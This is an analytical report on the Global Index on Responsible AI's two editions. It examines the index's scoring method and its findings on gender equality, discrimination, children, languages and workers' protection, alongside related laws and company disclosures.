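# What the Global Index on Responsible AI finds on human rights, gender equality, labour and inclusion

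## What does the index measure, and what does a score mean?

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) is an international ranking of countries by how far their laws, policies and programmes on artificial intelligence protect human rights. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, produces the index. Its two editions, published in June 2024 and July 2026, cover 138 and 135 countries respectively. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) defines responsible AI as the design, development, use and governance of AI in a way that respects all human rights and upholds the principles of AI ethics throughout a system's life. Researchers in each country look for evidence of what the government, universities, civil society groups and companies have done about AI, and a score out of 100 summarises what they find. They do not test AI systems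 for the index.

Most of the index's funding comes from the governments of a few rich countries. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) has funded both editions. IDRC also lists Global Affairs Canada, the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) and, through the Paris Peace Forum, France as funders of the first. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists IDRC and the United Kingdom's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as funders of the second. The index also ranks all four of these countries. Adams and colleagues state that the first report does not necessarily represent the views of IDRC, the Canadian government or USAID.

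The index uses human rights as its standard, an approach that goes back to *Designing a Rights-Based Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, 2022), a design paper by Rachel Adams, who now heads the Center. At the time, AI ethics consisted largely of voluntary principles. Human rights offered a firmer basis because governments had already agreed to them, and Adams counted more than 170 countries that had ratified the international bill of rights. Human rights also come with named duty-holders, a right to a remedy and some seventy years of practice in balancing competing interests. They require governments to do more than avoid harm. The right to privacy limits what a government may do, while rights to education or health care oblige it to provide services, and Adams wanted the index to cover both kinds of duty.

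Adams also listed the weaknesses of this choice. Treaties have little force where a state has not written them into its own law. Human rights law has traditionally placed duties on governments and few direct ones on companies, which is a problem because multinational companies hold much of the power over AI. Postcolonial critics point to the Western history of rights and ask who counted as human in it.

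Adams proposed to translate rights into items a researcher could look up by building on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation pairs values and principles with areas for policy action, so it is fairly easy to turn into a checklist. The other main source is the set of AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. The Center drew on both texts for the second edition.

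### How the first edition turned evidence into a score

The first edition divides responsible AI into 19 thematic areas, including gender equality, public procurement and access to remedy. In each country, one researcher answered 98 questions per area, 1,862 in all, about the period from November 2021 to November 2023. Quality assessors then reviewed the answers.

The index groups its evidence into three pillars. Government frameworks are national laws, regulations, policies, strategies or guidelines that address AI in relation to the topic. Government actions are steps to develop or carry out a framework, or initiatives that a government runs without one. The third pillar, non-state actors, covers the work of universities, civil society organisations and companies.

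The arithmetic, as Adams and colleagues describe it, has four steps. Each thematic area gets a score from 0 to 100 on each pillar. Averaging across the areas gives the country three pillar scores. A coefficient, specific to the country, then adjusts each pillar score. Finally the three adjusted scores, each multiplied by a weight, add up to the total. If the adjustment is a plain multiplication, which is the natural reading, the formula is:

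score = w₁c₁F + w₂c₂A + w₃c₃N

Here F, A and N are the average scores for frameworks, actions and non-state actors, the c's are the coefficients, and the w's are weights that sum to 1.

Adams and colleagues give no values for the weights or coefficients in their report and refer readers to the project's website for the full method, so readers cannot recalculate any country's total from the report alone. Puerta Pereira (2025) compared nine such indexes in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* and likewise wrote only that each pillar has "a specific weight".

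The sources of the coefficients, at least, are public. The World Bank supplies four series: rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness and control of corruption. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, supplies two: freedom of expression and belief, and freedom of association.

An example, in which all numbers and weights are invented, shows how much outside ratings of a country's institutions can matter. Countries A and B have identical AI laws and government programmes and equally active universities and civil society, but outside raters rate A's institutions much higher.

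| Pillar | Evidence score, both countries | Weight | Coefficient, A | Coefficient, B | Points, A | Points, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 60 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| Government actions | 40 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| Non-state actors | 50 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | | | | | 45.0 | 28.0 |

Both countries would score 50 without the coefficients, which lower A's score to 45 and B's to 28. Even with perfect evidence in all 19 areas, A could score at most 90 and B at most 56.

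Adams and colleagues used the coefficients to give "a more precise reflection of the effectiveness" of the evidence than a simple count would. This is reasonable, because a law on algorithmic discrimination does little if the courts do not work, but none of the six series is about AI. The four World Bank names match four of the Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), the paper on their method, describes these as composites of perception data from 35 sources, including household surveys, company surveys and expert assessments. So a country's AI score could fall because business people have come to think worse of its courts, even if its AI policy has not changed.

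The coefficients also fit poorly with the original design. In 2022 Adams planned to borrow from the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which requires governments to realise rights progressively, as far as their available resources allow. Assessors would have used a scale with three levels, for countries with low, middling and high resources, and so judged each country in light of its resources. Adams and colleagues describe no such tiers in 2024. Since poorer countries tend to get lower governance ratings, the coefficients probably lower the scores of the countries for which the plan would have made allowances.

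The coefficients seem defensible as a rough guess at enforcement. But they make the total a mix of AI policy and the general quality of government, and the report does not give the numbers needed to separate the two. Simple counts, such as the number of countries with a framework on a given topic, are not affected, because the coefficients apply only to the scores.

### What the second edition changed, and its overall results

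The Global Center on AI Governance rebuilt much of this for 2026. Its July announcement, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, lists five dimensions in place of the earlier three: trust and safety, labour and skills, inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, and the government's own use of AI in public services. The three pillars are also new: AI policy (laws, regulations and policies, and their implementation), civil society engagement, and enabling conditions. One local expert in each of the 135 countries gathered evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025. The Center counts more than 68,000 data points in the announcement and more than 100,000 in its annual report, and doesn't explain the difference.

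The most useful change is a separate test of implementation. Besides recording whether a country has a law, strategy or guideline on a topic, the researchers now look for signs that somebody is carrying it out, such as an institution in charge, a budget, a monitoring system or a consultation. The first edition could only estimate implementation indirectly, through its coefficients. The announcement includes no weights and no mention of whether coefficients are still used. The pillar on enabling conditions may have partly replaced them.

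On the new measure, the average country scores about 35. Countries in the Global North average 55, those in the Global South 27, and African countries 22. Norway leads with 74.66, ahead of Italy, Ireland, France and the Netherlands. Brazil (63.3) and Chile (61.91) score highest outside Europe, above Canada (55.17) and the United States (53.34). Nigeria (45.93) scores slightly higher than Singapore (45.21) and China (43.58), which suggests that the ranking is not a guide to which countries are good at AI.

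Where a framework is active, the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. A "case" appears to mean one country covering one topic, so a national strategy that covers six topics would count six times. The gap in legal force is wider, with 78% of framework cases in the Global South non-binding, or not legally enforceable, against 42% in the Global North. The implementation figure should be read with some caution because researchers can find only public evidence, so a ministry that implements a framework but publishes nothing about it will look the same as one that does nothing.

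The Global Center on AI Governance also reports fast growth in the South. Since the first edition, the average number of topics that a Global South country covers in its frameworks has risen 88%, from 2.5 to 4.7, while the Northern average has risen 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1. The gap still widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4, because Northern countries added 2.9 topics on average and Southern countries added 2.2.

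### What a score can show

Adams and colleagues say that the first edition does not measure whether anyone designs or uses AI systems responsibly, or what large technology companies do in different parts of the world. It also does not measure the quality of the policies it records, and instead uses evidence of government action and outside ratings as proxies. In a June 2024 release, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) wrote that the evidence served to measure "the effectiveness of government policies", but the report's account is more trustworthy. Puerta Pereira likewise reads the index as a measure of stated commitments and policies rather than of actual AI deployment.

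A high first-edition score means researchers found documented activity on many topics in a country with good governance ratings. It is not evidence that someone there who loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm will get it back.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field that reuses the first edition's data, warns that a low score does not necessarily mean disregard. The country may be at an early stage of using AI, or its institutions may lack the capacity to write AI-specific rules. Adams and colleagues concede part of this, since they expect governments to give AI governance low priority where few people use the technology. Their definition of a framework may also explain some low scores, because it covers only national or federal instruments that address AI. It excludes state and provincial laws and, it seems,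 general anti-discrimination statutes that bind the users of an algorithm without mentioning algorithms. A country could protect people reasonably well through such laws and still score badly.

Countries with similar total scores can also be quite different. In 2024 Japan scored fairly low on frameworks and high on actions, while Slovenia did the reverse, but their total scores were similar. The second edition's dimension scores also need careful interpretation. Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* reports that Jordan ranked 20th in the world for labour and skills, and credits this to retraining programmes and AI literacy, which are different from rights at work.

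The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI reports that nearly 6 billion people live in countries without adequate measures to protect or promote their human rights in the context of AI. But its population figures show 2,505 million people in countries scoring up to 25 and 3,751 million in countries scoring between 25 and 50. The total is 6,256 million, so "more than 6 billion" would have been correct. The chart with these figures also shows 729 million people in each of the two upper bands, which looks like a copying error.

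The error in the sum matters less than the choice of threshold. Adams and colleagues offer no argument for treating a score of 50 as the line between adequate and inadequate protection. With a threshold of 25, the figure drops to 2.5 billion. Of the 34 countries between the two thresholds, 79% had a national AI strategy. Most such strategies lack legal force, so "inadequate" may well be the right word for these countries too, but that is a judgement that population figures cannot settle. The data support the claim that about 6.3 billion people lived in countries that scored 50 or less.

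### Comparing the two editions

The Global Center on AI Governance wants the index to track change, and it promised "time-series comparisons" in its call for a new website, *Open Call* (2025). The second edition's evidence period starts where the first's ends, but nearly everything else about the instrument has changed. The list of countries is different (41 African countries in the first edition, 39 in the second), the Center has revised and regrouped the topics, and the pillars and the implementation test are new.

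This problem affects changes in rank most. Nigerian outlets celebrated the country's climb from 80th place in 2024 to 38th in 2026, in reports that Ground News' *Africa* collects. New policy may explain much of the climb, but a new set of pillars would have changed the rankings even if no government had acted. The same caution applies to the Netherlands' fall from first place to fifth.

Counts of countries can be compared between editions more reliably, though still only roughly. In the first edition 39% of countries, about 54, had a national AI strategy. In the second, 73 have "a national AI policy or equivalent framework", and some of the increase may come from including equivalent frameworks. The average number of topics per country could also rise just because the list of topics became longer or broader, and the Center does not say in the announcement whether it held the list constant.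 Some counts do not add up exactly. The first edition found 24 countries with frameworks on gender and the Center reports 29 new ones, which makes 53, but the second edition's total is 55. A discrepancy of two hardly matters beside a rise of that size, but it would matter much more for labour protection, where the count went from 33 countries to 39.

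## How well do countries protect women, marginalised groups and minority languages?

By the second edition of the index, 55 countries had a law, policy or strategy on AI that addressed gender equality, up from 24 in the first. The same number had one that addressed children's rights, and 47 had one that addressed cultural and linguistic diversity. But fewer than half of the countries with a framework on gender or on children showed evidence of carrying it out, and few governments required AI developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems to local conditions.

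### What counts as protection

The first edition scored each of these topics as a separate thematic area. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual survey, summarises three of the definitions. Under bias and unfair discrimination, researchers looked for laws, oversight bodies and enforcement that explicitly address discriminatory results from AI, and for civil society groups that monitor bias independently. Discriminatory results can come from unrepresentative data, poor design or older social inequalities, and they count even if nobody intended them. For example, a bank's credit model might reject too many women because the bank lent mostly to men in the past.

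Gender equality covers efforts to prevent gender bias and protect equal rights for people of all gender identities in the design, development and use of AI. Cultural and linguistic diversity covers measures that protect local languages, dialects, indigenous knowledge and cultural diversity in general. Adams and colleagues do not define children's rights in their report.

These definitions overlap. A rule against hiring software that marks down women would count under both gender equality and bias, so adding up the counts for different topics would include some rules twice. The definitions also cover measures of very different strength. Adams and colleagues praise both South Korea's AI ethics guidelines, under which disadvantaged people should be guaranteed access to AI, and Chile's standard bidding documents for public AI projects, which ask suppliers to analyse their systems for bias and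 use statistical measures of fairness. An official can check whether a supplier has done what the Chilean documents ask, while the Korean guideline mostly states an aim.

### Gender equality

Gender equality was one of the lowest-scoring areas in the first edition. Thirty-seven governments, six of them in Africa, had started an initiative on gender and AI, while 24 had included the subject in a framework. Canada and the Netherlands scored highest, and the United States and Brazil were in the middle of the scale. Adams and colleagues found that commitment to gender equality fell significantly as countries' total scores fell.

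| Evidence on gender and AI | First edition (138 countries) | Second edition (135 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Government framework | 24 (17%) | 55 (41%) |
| Framework with evidence of implementation | not measured | 24 (18%) |
| Government initiative, with or without a framework | 37 (27%) | no figure announced |
| At least one active non-state actor | 67 (49%) | no figure announced |

In the table, 24 countries had a framework on gender in the first edition, and 24 were carrying one out in the second. The match is a coincidence, and they need not be the same countries. The figures also do not show that activity fell from 37 countries to 24, because the 37 include governments that ran a project without any framework.

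The number of countries with a framework that addresses gender rose from 24 to 55, an increase of 31, but the Global Center on AI Governance counts 29 countries as new to the subject and does not explain the difference. The share of countries with such a framework more than doubled, although a broader reading of what "addresses gender" means could have contributed to the rise.

Implementation is weaker. The 24 countries implementing a framework on gender are 44% of the 55 that have one, compared with an average of 55% across all topics. One possible explanation is that many of the frameworks are new. About half of the 55 countries took up the subject only during the second edition's evidence period, which lasted less than two years, and ministries need time to appoint staff and find a budget. If this is the main reason, the implementation rate should be clearly higher among countries that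 already had a framework in 2023, but the Center's announcement does not separate the two groups. Another possible explanation is that many of these frameworks are strategies that include a paragraph on women but make nobody responsible for acting on it. Adams and colleagues reported signs of this in 2024, writing that many broad AI strategies lacked specific measures on human rights concerns such as gender equality.

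### AI-facilitated violence

AI makes it much easier to fabricate sexual images of a real person or harass somebody from hundreds of fake accounts. The Global Center on AI Governance concludes that protection from gendered harms remains limited. Its closest figure is that 49 countries (36%) have frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence.

That figure is hard to interpret because the indicator combines two different problems. A country that bans deepfakes of politicians before an election would presumably be among the 49, even if it did nothing for a schoolgirl whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her. So far fewer than 49 countries could have a framework on violence against women through AI. The count probably also leaves out general criminal laws on harassment or intimate images, which may cover AI-made material. The figure does show that 86 of the 135 countries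 have no AI framework on either problem.

The Gender in Digital Coalition (2026), an advocacy organisation, objects to policies that group harms in this way. In a contribution to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, it argues that "general online safety language" hides what happens to women, and that governments should treat gendered harms from AI as a human rights concern in their own right. It says existing frameworks are fragmented and lack "enforceable entry points", which leaves gaps in protection and remedy. It also says voluntary commitments by companies and states have failed, and asks for binding duties, including compulsory assessments of how AI systems affect people of different genders.

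This is a campaigning document, not a survey of laws, but it fits the index's results fairly well. Most framework cases in the Global South have no legal force, and the Coalition would not accept a non-binding strategy as protection. By that standard, the rise from 24 countries to 55 would be much less impressive. A defender of the strategies could reply that governments often name a problem in a strategy before they legislate on it. The second edition's figures cannot settle this, because the Center did not state in its announcement how many of the 55 gender frameworks are binding.

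Some international work already treats gendered violence as a separate subject. The UN's Working Group on discrimination against women and girls asked for contributions to a 2026 report on gender equality, the digital space and AI. APC (2025), an international network of civil society organisations, contributed material from its research on AI and technology-facilitated gender-based violence.

The number of frameworks doesn't show how often the abuse happens. The Global Center on AI Governance says in its annual report that it and the University of Cape Town lead an African research hub on AI safety, which is working with community organisations to classify and register the harms that AI causes to women and girls. Such a register might help researchers check whether countries with a framework have fewer cases or deal with them better.

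### Discrimination, children and disability

Adams and colleagues report that areas concerning marginalised or underserved groups scored among the lowest in the first edition, and conclude that few governments saw inclusion and equity in AI as a priority. The scores for individual areas are more mixed. Their chart appears to list the 19 areas from highest to lowest score, with bias and unfair discrimination 10th, children's rights 14th, cultural and linguistic diversity 15th and gender equality 17th. The two lowest areas, public procurement and competition authorities, have little to do with attitudes to marginalised groups.

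So the low scores may reflect how general most AI strategies were at the time. A government writing about innovation and ethics will probably mention fairness, but it can easily leave out children, minority languages or the competition regulator. The conclusion about priorities is plausible, since a government that cared a lot about a group would probably have mentioned it, but the scores alone do not show it.

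Stanford HAI describes the first-edition scores for bias and discrimination as fairly low everywhere. The United States and Canada scored highest, while much of Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia scored below 20. Adams and colleagues found that bias was not a relatively strong area even for the countries with the highest total scores. The Center's July 2026 announcement has no separate figure for bias, so the first edition remains the baseline.

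In 2024 Adams and colleagues found that only the top-scoring countries properly considered children's rights. By the second edition, 55 countries (41%) had frameworks that address them. Of these, 27 (49%) showed evidence of implementation, a slightly higher rate than for gender but below the average for all topics.

The Global Center on AI Governance contrasts this with AI literacy, which means teaching people to understand and use AI. On literacy, 71 countries have a framework and 106 show some activity. The Center interprets this to mean that governments are preparing future generations for the AI economy without protecting them from AI's harms. The contrast is real, but literacy is also the easier task. Few people object to adding AI to a school curriculum, whereas protecting children means restricting how companies use children's data and what they can offer children.

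Disability is the least visible of these topics. Adams and colleagues promised in 2024 that the second edition would include a thematic area on AI and persons with disabilities. The Center seems to have followed through at least as far as data collection. In September 2025 it trained about 150 researchers on the gender and inclusion indicators, with sessions on gender equality, children's rights and the rights of persons with disabilities. But its July 2026 announcement contains no results on disability. A country's AI policy can matter a great deal to disabled people, for example when an employer uses software that scores video interviews and marks down an applicant with a speech impairment.

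### What universities and civil society do

In the first edition, universities and civil society groups did more than governments on gender, bias, languages and labour. At least one non-state actor was active on gender in 67 countries, almost three times the number of countries with a government framework on it. Adams and colleagues say that these organisations were "pulling up performance" in equality and inclusion.

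Much of this work is research and advocacy. A technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya studied AI assistants and found biased algorithms and stereotyped portrayals of women. It warned that African countries could import gender bias along with foreign technology. The Costa Rica Institute of Technology published a report on feminist AI, and an independent institute in Pakistan examined how algorithmic decisions threaten the right to equality. In the United States, the Algorithmic Justice League proposed paying outsiders who discover bias in a system, much as software companies pay hackers who report security flaws. Its report included a case study of such a contest at Twitter.

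The comparison with governments is a bit unfair, however, because a country has one national government but may have dozens of universities and hundreds of civil society groups, and a single active one was enough for it to join the 67. The Index found 54 initiatives on gender led by civil society and 45 led by academic institutions, an average of about one and a half for each of the 67 countries, not counting those led by companies. In many of these countries, the whole non-state effort may have been one report or one series of workshops. The other 71 countries had no non-state initiatives on gender.

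Non-state work was one of the index's three pillars, so a university's work could raise its country's score on gender equality even if the government did nothing. A university's report gives no legal protection to a woman denied a loan by a biased algorithm, though it might eventually lead to a better law. In the second edition, the Global Center on AI Governance found that civil society in Africa concentrates on raising awareness, building skills and working together, and that fewer initiatives deal with accountability and oversight. That focus is understandable for groups with small budgets, but it leaves the work of checking on governments and companies largely undone.

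### Languages

AI systems learn mostly from text, and some languages have far more text online than others. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented on the internet, which limits how well AI can serve billions of people. A farmer who asks a chatbot about a crop disease in one of these languages may get a worse answer than someone who asks in English.

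In the first edition, few countries were doing anything about this. The regional shares, which Stanford HAI reproduces from the index's data, varied widely.

| Region | Countries with a government framework | Countries with a government programme | Countries with non-state activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2% | 7% | 39% |
| Asia and Oceania | 27% | 37% | 70% |
| Caribbean | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Europe | 38% | 31% | 59% |
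| Middle East | 33% | 22% | 67% |
| North America | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| South and Central America | 7% | 14% | 43% |

The first edition covered 41 African countries, so the African figures correspond to one country with a framework, three with a government programme and 16 with non-state activity. Africa has a very large number of languages and arguably the most to gain from such policies. The North American percentages are high mainly because the region has so few countries. They are consistent with a group of three, in which one country accounts for 33%.

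By the second edition, 47 countries (35%) had frameworks that address cultural and linguistic diversity, and 52 (39%) had government-led initiatives. Governments are willing to pay for language technology themselves, but the Global Center on AI Governance says few countries require developers to use diverse datasets or adapt their systems to local contexts.

The Center treats this as a failing, and for large markets it probably is one. But if a small country told a foreign AI company to support a language with 200,000 speakers, the company might withdraw its product. Paying local researchers to record speech and collect texts may achieve more, if developers then use the material. Mexico's Ministry of Culture, for example, contributed research to Woolaroo, a machine-learning project to preserve endangered languages. In Mexico, the project covers Mayan and Tepehua. In New Zealand, an AI industry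 forum set up a Māori advisory panel to bring Māori perspectives into its work and examine how AI affects Māori communities.

Slovenia's government made language part of its main AI policy. Its national AI programme up to 2025 describes Slovene as a key part of cultural identity and English-dominated digital services as a threat to the language's use. The programme therefore promotes the development of AI in Slovene. It also describes AI as a way to preserve cultural heritage and archives. Slovenia was among the higher scorers on cultural and linguistic diversity in the Index's first edition.

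Some AI models that do well in standard Slovene do much worse in one of its dialects. Stanford HAI reports results from a commonsense reasoning test in the standard language and in the dialect of Cerkno, a town in western Slovenia. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 99.8% of questions correctly in standard Slovene and 88.6% in the dialect. The drop was much larger for Llama 3.3 (87.0% to 53.6%) and Mistral Medium 3.1 (90.0% to 53.2%). Each question has two possible answers, so these last two models did little better than guessing in the dialect. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Still, the results suggest that support for a national language does not automatically reach people who speak a variety of it, and the index's definition explicitly includes dialects.

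Local development helps in some cases. A model by the regional company Arabic.AI scored highest on a set of seven Arabic tests, with 0.86 against 0.82 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.81 for GPT-5.1. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first in a public comparison across more than 20 Indian languages. A government that wants good AI in its languages therefore has no general reason to build its own model rather than supply data to the large companies.

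Some of those companies are among the 60 signatories, including leading AI laboratories and governments, that set a shared goal in September 2026. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), they aim to make AI usable, including by voice, in the languages of over three billion people within five years. This could easily do more for speakers of neglected languages than the 47 national frameworks, because the laboratories control the models. But speakers whose languages the signatories leave out have no way to enforce the pledge.

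## Do governments protect workers as AI enters the workplace?

Only a minority do, judging by laws and policies that specifically address AI. In the second edition of the index, 39 of 135 countries (29%) had a framework on labour protection and AI, while 72 (53%) had one on reskilling, or training workers for new tasks and jobs. The first edition found 33 countries with a labour protection framework, so the number has barely grown, while the number with one on gender has more than doubled.

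### What counts as labour protection

The first edition called this thematic area "labour protection and the right to work". Adams and colleagues leave the formal definition to the project's website, but their examples cover people whose employers use AI to hire, evaluate or manage them, people who may lose their jobs to AI, and people who find work through apps. One example is a pilot scheme in Kazakhstan that offered social protection to platform workers.

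The area also covers workers in new AI-related industries. These include data workers, who label images or rate chatbot answers so that developers can train their models. T20 South Africa, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, writes that most data workers live in the Global South and are still overlooked in policy debates. A national framework may do little to protect them if the company that sets their deadlines and pay is abroad. T20 South Africa therefore proposes a due diligence framework that would hold AI developers responsible for conditions along their supply chains.

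Training workers is different from protecting them. A course on AI tools may help a call-centre agent keep her job, but it does not stop her employer from using software to score her tone of voice and cut her bonus. A law can combine training and protection, for instance by giving workers a right to paid retraining before a company replaces them.

The difference matters because most workers exposed to AI will probably keep their jobs. About one in four workers worldwide are in jobs exposed to AI, but only a small share are in jobs highly exposed to automation, according to *AI, Digitalisation and the Transformation of Jobs* (2026), a summary of a July 2026 session by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. The summary also describes the spread across sectors of algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks, monitors staff or rates their performance.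 Training does little to help workers whose main problem is the software that sets their shifts.

### From 33 countries to 39

Of the 33 frameworks in the first edition, Adams and colleagues classed only 7 as enforceable laws. The other 26 were strategies, policies and guidelines with limited enforceability. So about 5% of the 138 countries had an enforceable law on AI and labour protection.

The Spanish version of the first report, GIRAI (2026), also counts 39 governments that had taken some action on the subject and 64 countries with at least one active university, company or civil society group. Frameworks were most common in the Middle East (56% of countries) and Europe (50%), and rare in Africa (10%) and in Asia and Oceania (13%). The Middle East and Europe had about 21 frameworks between them. Only 7 laws existed worldwide, so at least 14 of those 21 frameworks must have been non-binding.

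The increase to 39 countries is small enough that changes in method between the two editions could explain it. The Global Center on AI Governance does not say in its announcement how many of the 39 frameworks are enforceable, which is probably the most important number for workers. Labour got less follow-up than other topics after the first edition. The Center published eight human rights briefs, listed in *Unpacking AI's Human Rights Challenges*, including one on gender and one on languages but none on labour.

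### Do governments favour skills over rights?

The Center concludes that governments are investing in AI skills but neglecting workers' rights. The counts give this some support. Even if all 39 countries with a labour protection framework also have one on reskilling, 33 others have a reskilling framework but no protection framework. In 2024, Adams and colleagues similarly wrote that efforts to train workforces did not correlate with sufficient protection, but they gave no statistic.

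The Center's figure counts countries that have a framework document on reskilling, but it does not show how much any of them spent. The first edition had no separate area for reskilling the general workforce, so there is no way to tell whether the gap between skills and protection is growing. The gap is not very surprising, since training, like AI literacy in schools, meets less resistance than rules for companies.

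The Center also reports that few countries address workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively over AI, but it doesn't give a number. These rights matter because a single warehouse worker has little chance of changing the program that sets everyone's targets, whereas a union can negotiate over those targets.

AI ethics guidelines have the same gap. Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026) reports on a working paper by Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan of the ILO. They cite a review of 245 AI ethics guidelines, which found that more than 60% discuss work but fewer than 20% mention the ILO or its standards. They found that AI ethics and labour standards largely agree on justice and on avoiding harm, but that AI ethics focuses on individuals and has no clear equivalent to the right of collective bargaining. Governments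 that base their AI strategies on such guidelines may leave out unions simply because the guidelines do.

### Labour laws that do not mention AI

The index probably misses a good deal of protection that workers already have, because it counts only frameworks that address AI. A labour code that protects all employees from unfair dismissal would not count, even though it applies when a manager fires someone on an AI program's recommendation. The Center does not mention any change to this counting rule in its 2026 announcement.

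British data protection law is a general law, but its rules on monitoring staff also cover AI tools and people who work from home. According to *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026), employers must have a legitimate purpose for monitoring, keep it necessary and proportionate, and tell workers about it. They may monitor staff secretly only in exceptional circumstances, such as a substantiated suspicion of serious misconduct, and must assess the risks to workers beforehand.

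The *Labour Rights Index* (2026), from the WageIndicator Foundation and the Centre for Labour Research, scores general labour and social security laws in 168 countries. It finds that 49.9% of people in these countries live where the law gives reasonable access to decent work. That is a share of people, so it cannot be compared directly with the 29% of countries that have a labour protection framework on AI. The index also does not measure compliance. Still, it seems very likely that some of the 96 countries without a framework on AI and labour protect workers better than some of the 39 that have one, because a sentence about workers in a national AI strategy may count as a framework even where unions are weak and labour courts ineffective.

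Older laws have gaps. An employee may have the right to challenge her dismissal in court but no way to find out that software recommended it or what criteria the software used. Many platform workers are formally classed as self-employed, so much of the labour code may not apply to them. Rules written for AI can fill these gaps, so it makes sense for the index to look for such rules.

But the index probably exaggerates the contrast between skills and rights because it leaves out general law. Most countries have some general labour law that can protect workers without mentioning AI, whereas a programme to teach people about AI will almost always mention it. The figures support the claim that governments have adopted more frameworks on AI skills than on labour protection, but whether governments neglect workers' rights depends partly on the laws left out.

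### Africa's high implementation rate

In the second edition, the researchers found evidence of implementation for 65.52% of African frameworks on labour and skills, compared with 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability. Labour and skills is the only dimension in which Africa exceeds the global average.

However, the dimension combines labour protection with training, and the Center's announcement has no breakdown by indicator. The closest thing to one is in *AI Strategies and the Informal Economy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The paper uses the 2026 index data and finds that African governments back the most implementation programmes in AI literacy, reskilling and public-sector skills, and not in labour protection.

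The number of cases also seems to be small, since the rate of 65.52% matches 19 cases out of 29, spread over 39 countries. This rate is possible even if governments had implemented no labour protections. As a hypothetical example, if 5 of the 29 cases were about labour protection and governments had implemented none of those but 19 of the other 24, the overall rate would still be 65.52%.

Training programmes also leave more public evidence. A ministry usually announces a new AI course, while a labour inspector who examines a company's scheduling software may publish nothing.

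### What an enforceable rule can do

Adams and colleagues single out laws in Portugal, Greece and Croatia as good examples. Portugal is one of the few countries to address bargaining, having amended its Labour Code in April 2023 to provide for collective agreements on the use of AI. The right to equal treatment now explicitly covers decisions based on algorithms, and union representatives can see all the parameters and criteria an employer's algorithm uses. If a supermarket's software keeps giving the worst shifts to parents of young children, the union can ask which criteria it applies and has a legal basis for objecting.

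Greece's Law 4961/2022 covers AI in hiring and evaluation, including on digital platforms, and the labour inspectorate can penalise employers who break it. According to Adams and colleagues, employers must carry out impact assessments to safeguard workers' rights. But the law itself appears to require only public bodies to assess an algorithm's impact. Private employers must tell workers and applicants, before first using such a system, which parameters its decisions are based on. Greece would count as having an enforceable law under either reading, but private employees have less protection under the second.

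Croatia added a chapter on platform work to its labour law in 2022. It gives workers data protection rights and requires human involvement in automated decisions, so an app should not be able to dismiss a courier unless someone at the company reviews the case. The first edition of the index recorded the chapter before it took effect in January 2024.

The EU has since adopted similar rules for all its members. Under the Platform Work Directive of October 2024, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or their private conversations. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, which was more than a year after the second edition's evidence period ended. The directive alone may therefore considerably raise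 the number of countries with binding rules in a third edition. It does not help an office worker whose employer ranks staff with software, though the Portuguese and Greek laws do.

In June 2026 the International Labour Conference also adopted a global standard for platform work, the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention. IndustriALL (2026), a global union federation, describes it as the first binding international standard for a sector with more than 150 million workers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, the convention requires transparency about automated decisions and access to human review when a platform suspends an account. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work as covered, so the convention could help some of the people who label data for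 AI companies. But it has legal force only in countries that ratify it and put it into their own law.

### What companies disclose

Governments often learn late what employers are doing. The World Benchmarking Alliance argues in *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026) that the largest decisions about AI and work happen inside companies, often ahead of regulation, while policymakers usually see only labour statistics that lag behind those decisions.

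The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO looked for public evidence of what 2,972 companies do about AI.

| Publicly disclosed measure | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| AI training or reskilling of any kind | 31% |
| Structured training across the organisation | 12% |
| Training with figures on participation or impact | 8.1% |
| Policy to limit AI's negative effects on workers | 14% |
| Internal channel for employees' complaints about AI | 2.3% |

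Roughly twice as many companies disclose training as disclose a protective policy, which is similar to the ratio between countries with the two kinds of framework. The company figures have a similar weakness, because a company that publishes nothing may still have a policy, as the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO acknowledge. About a quarter of the companies with a complaints channel for AI use their general whistleblowing system, and many other companies presumably have such a system but don't mention AI in connection with it.

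Many of the published policies are too vague to check. A promise to protect employees from AI bias, for example, leaves unclear what the company will do. A rule that every screening tool must pass a yearly bias audit would be specific enough to check. Of the 447 companies that say they use AI in human resources, only 7.4% (about 33) say they consult staff responsible for diversity and inclusion.

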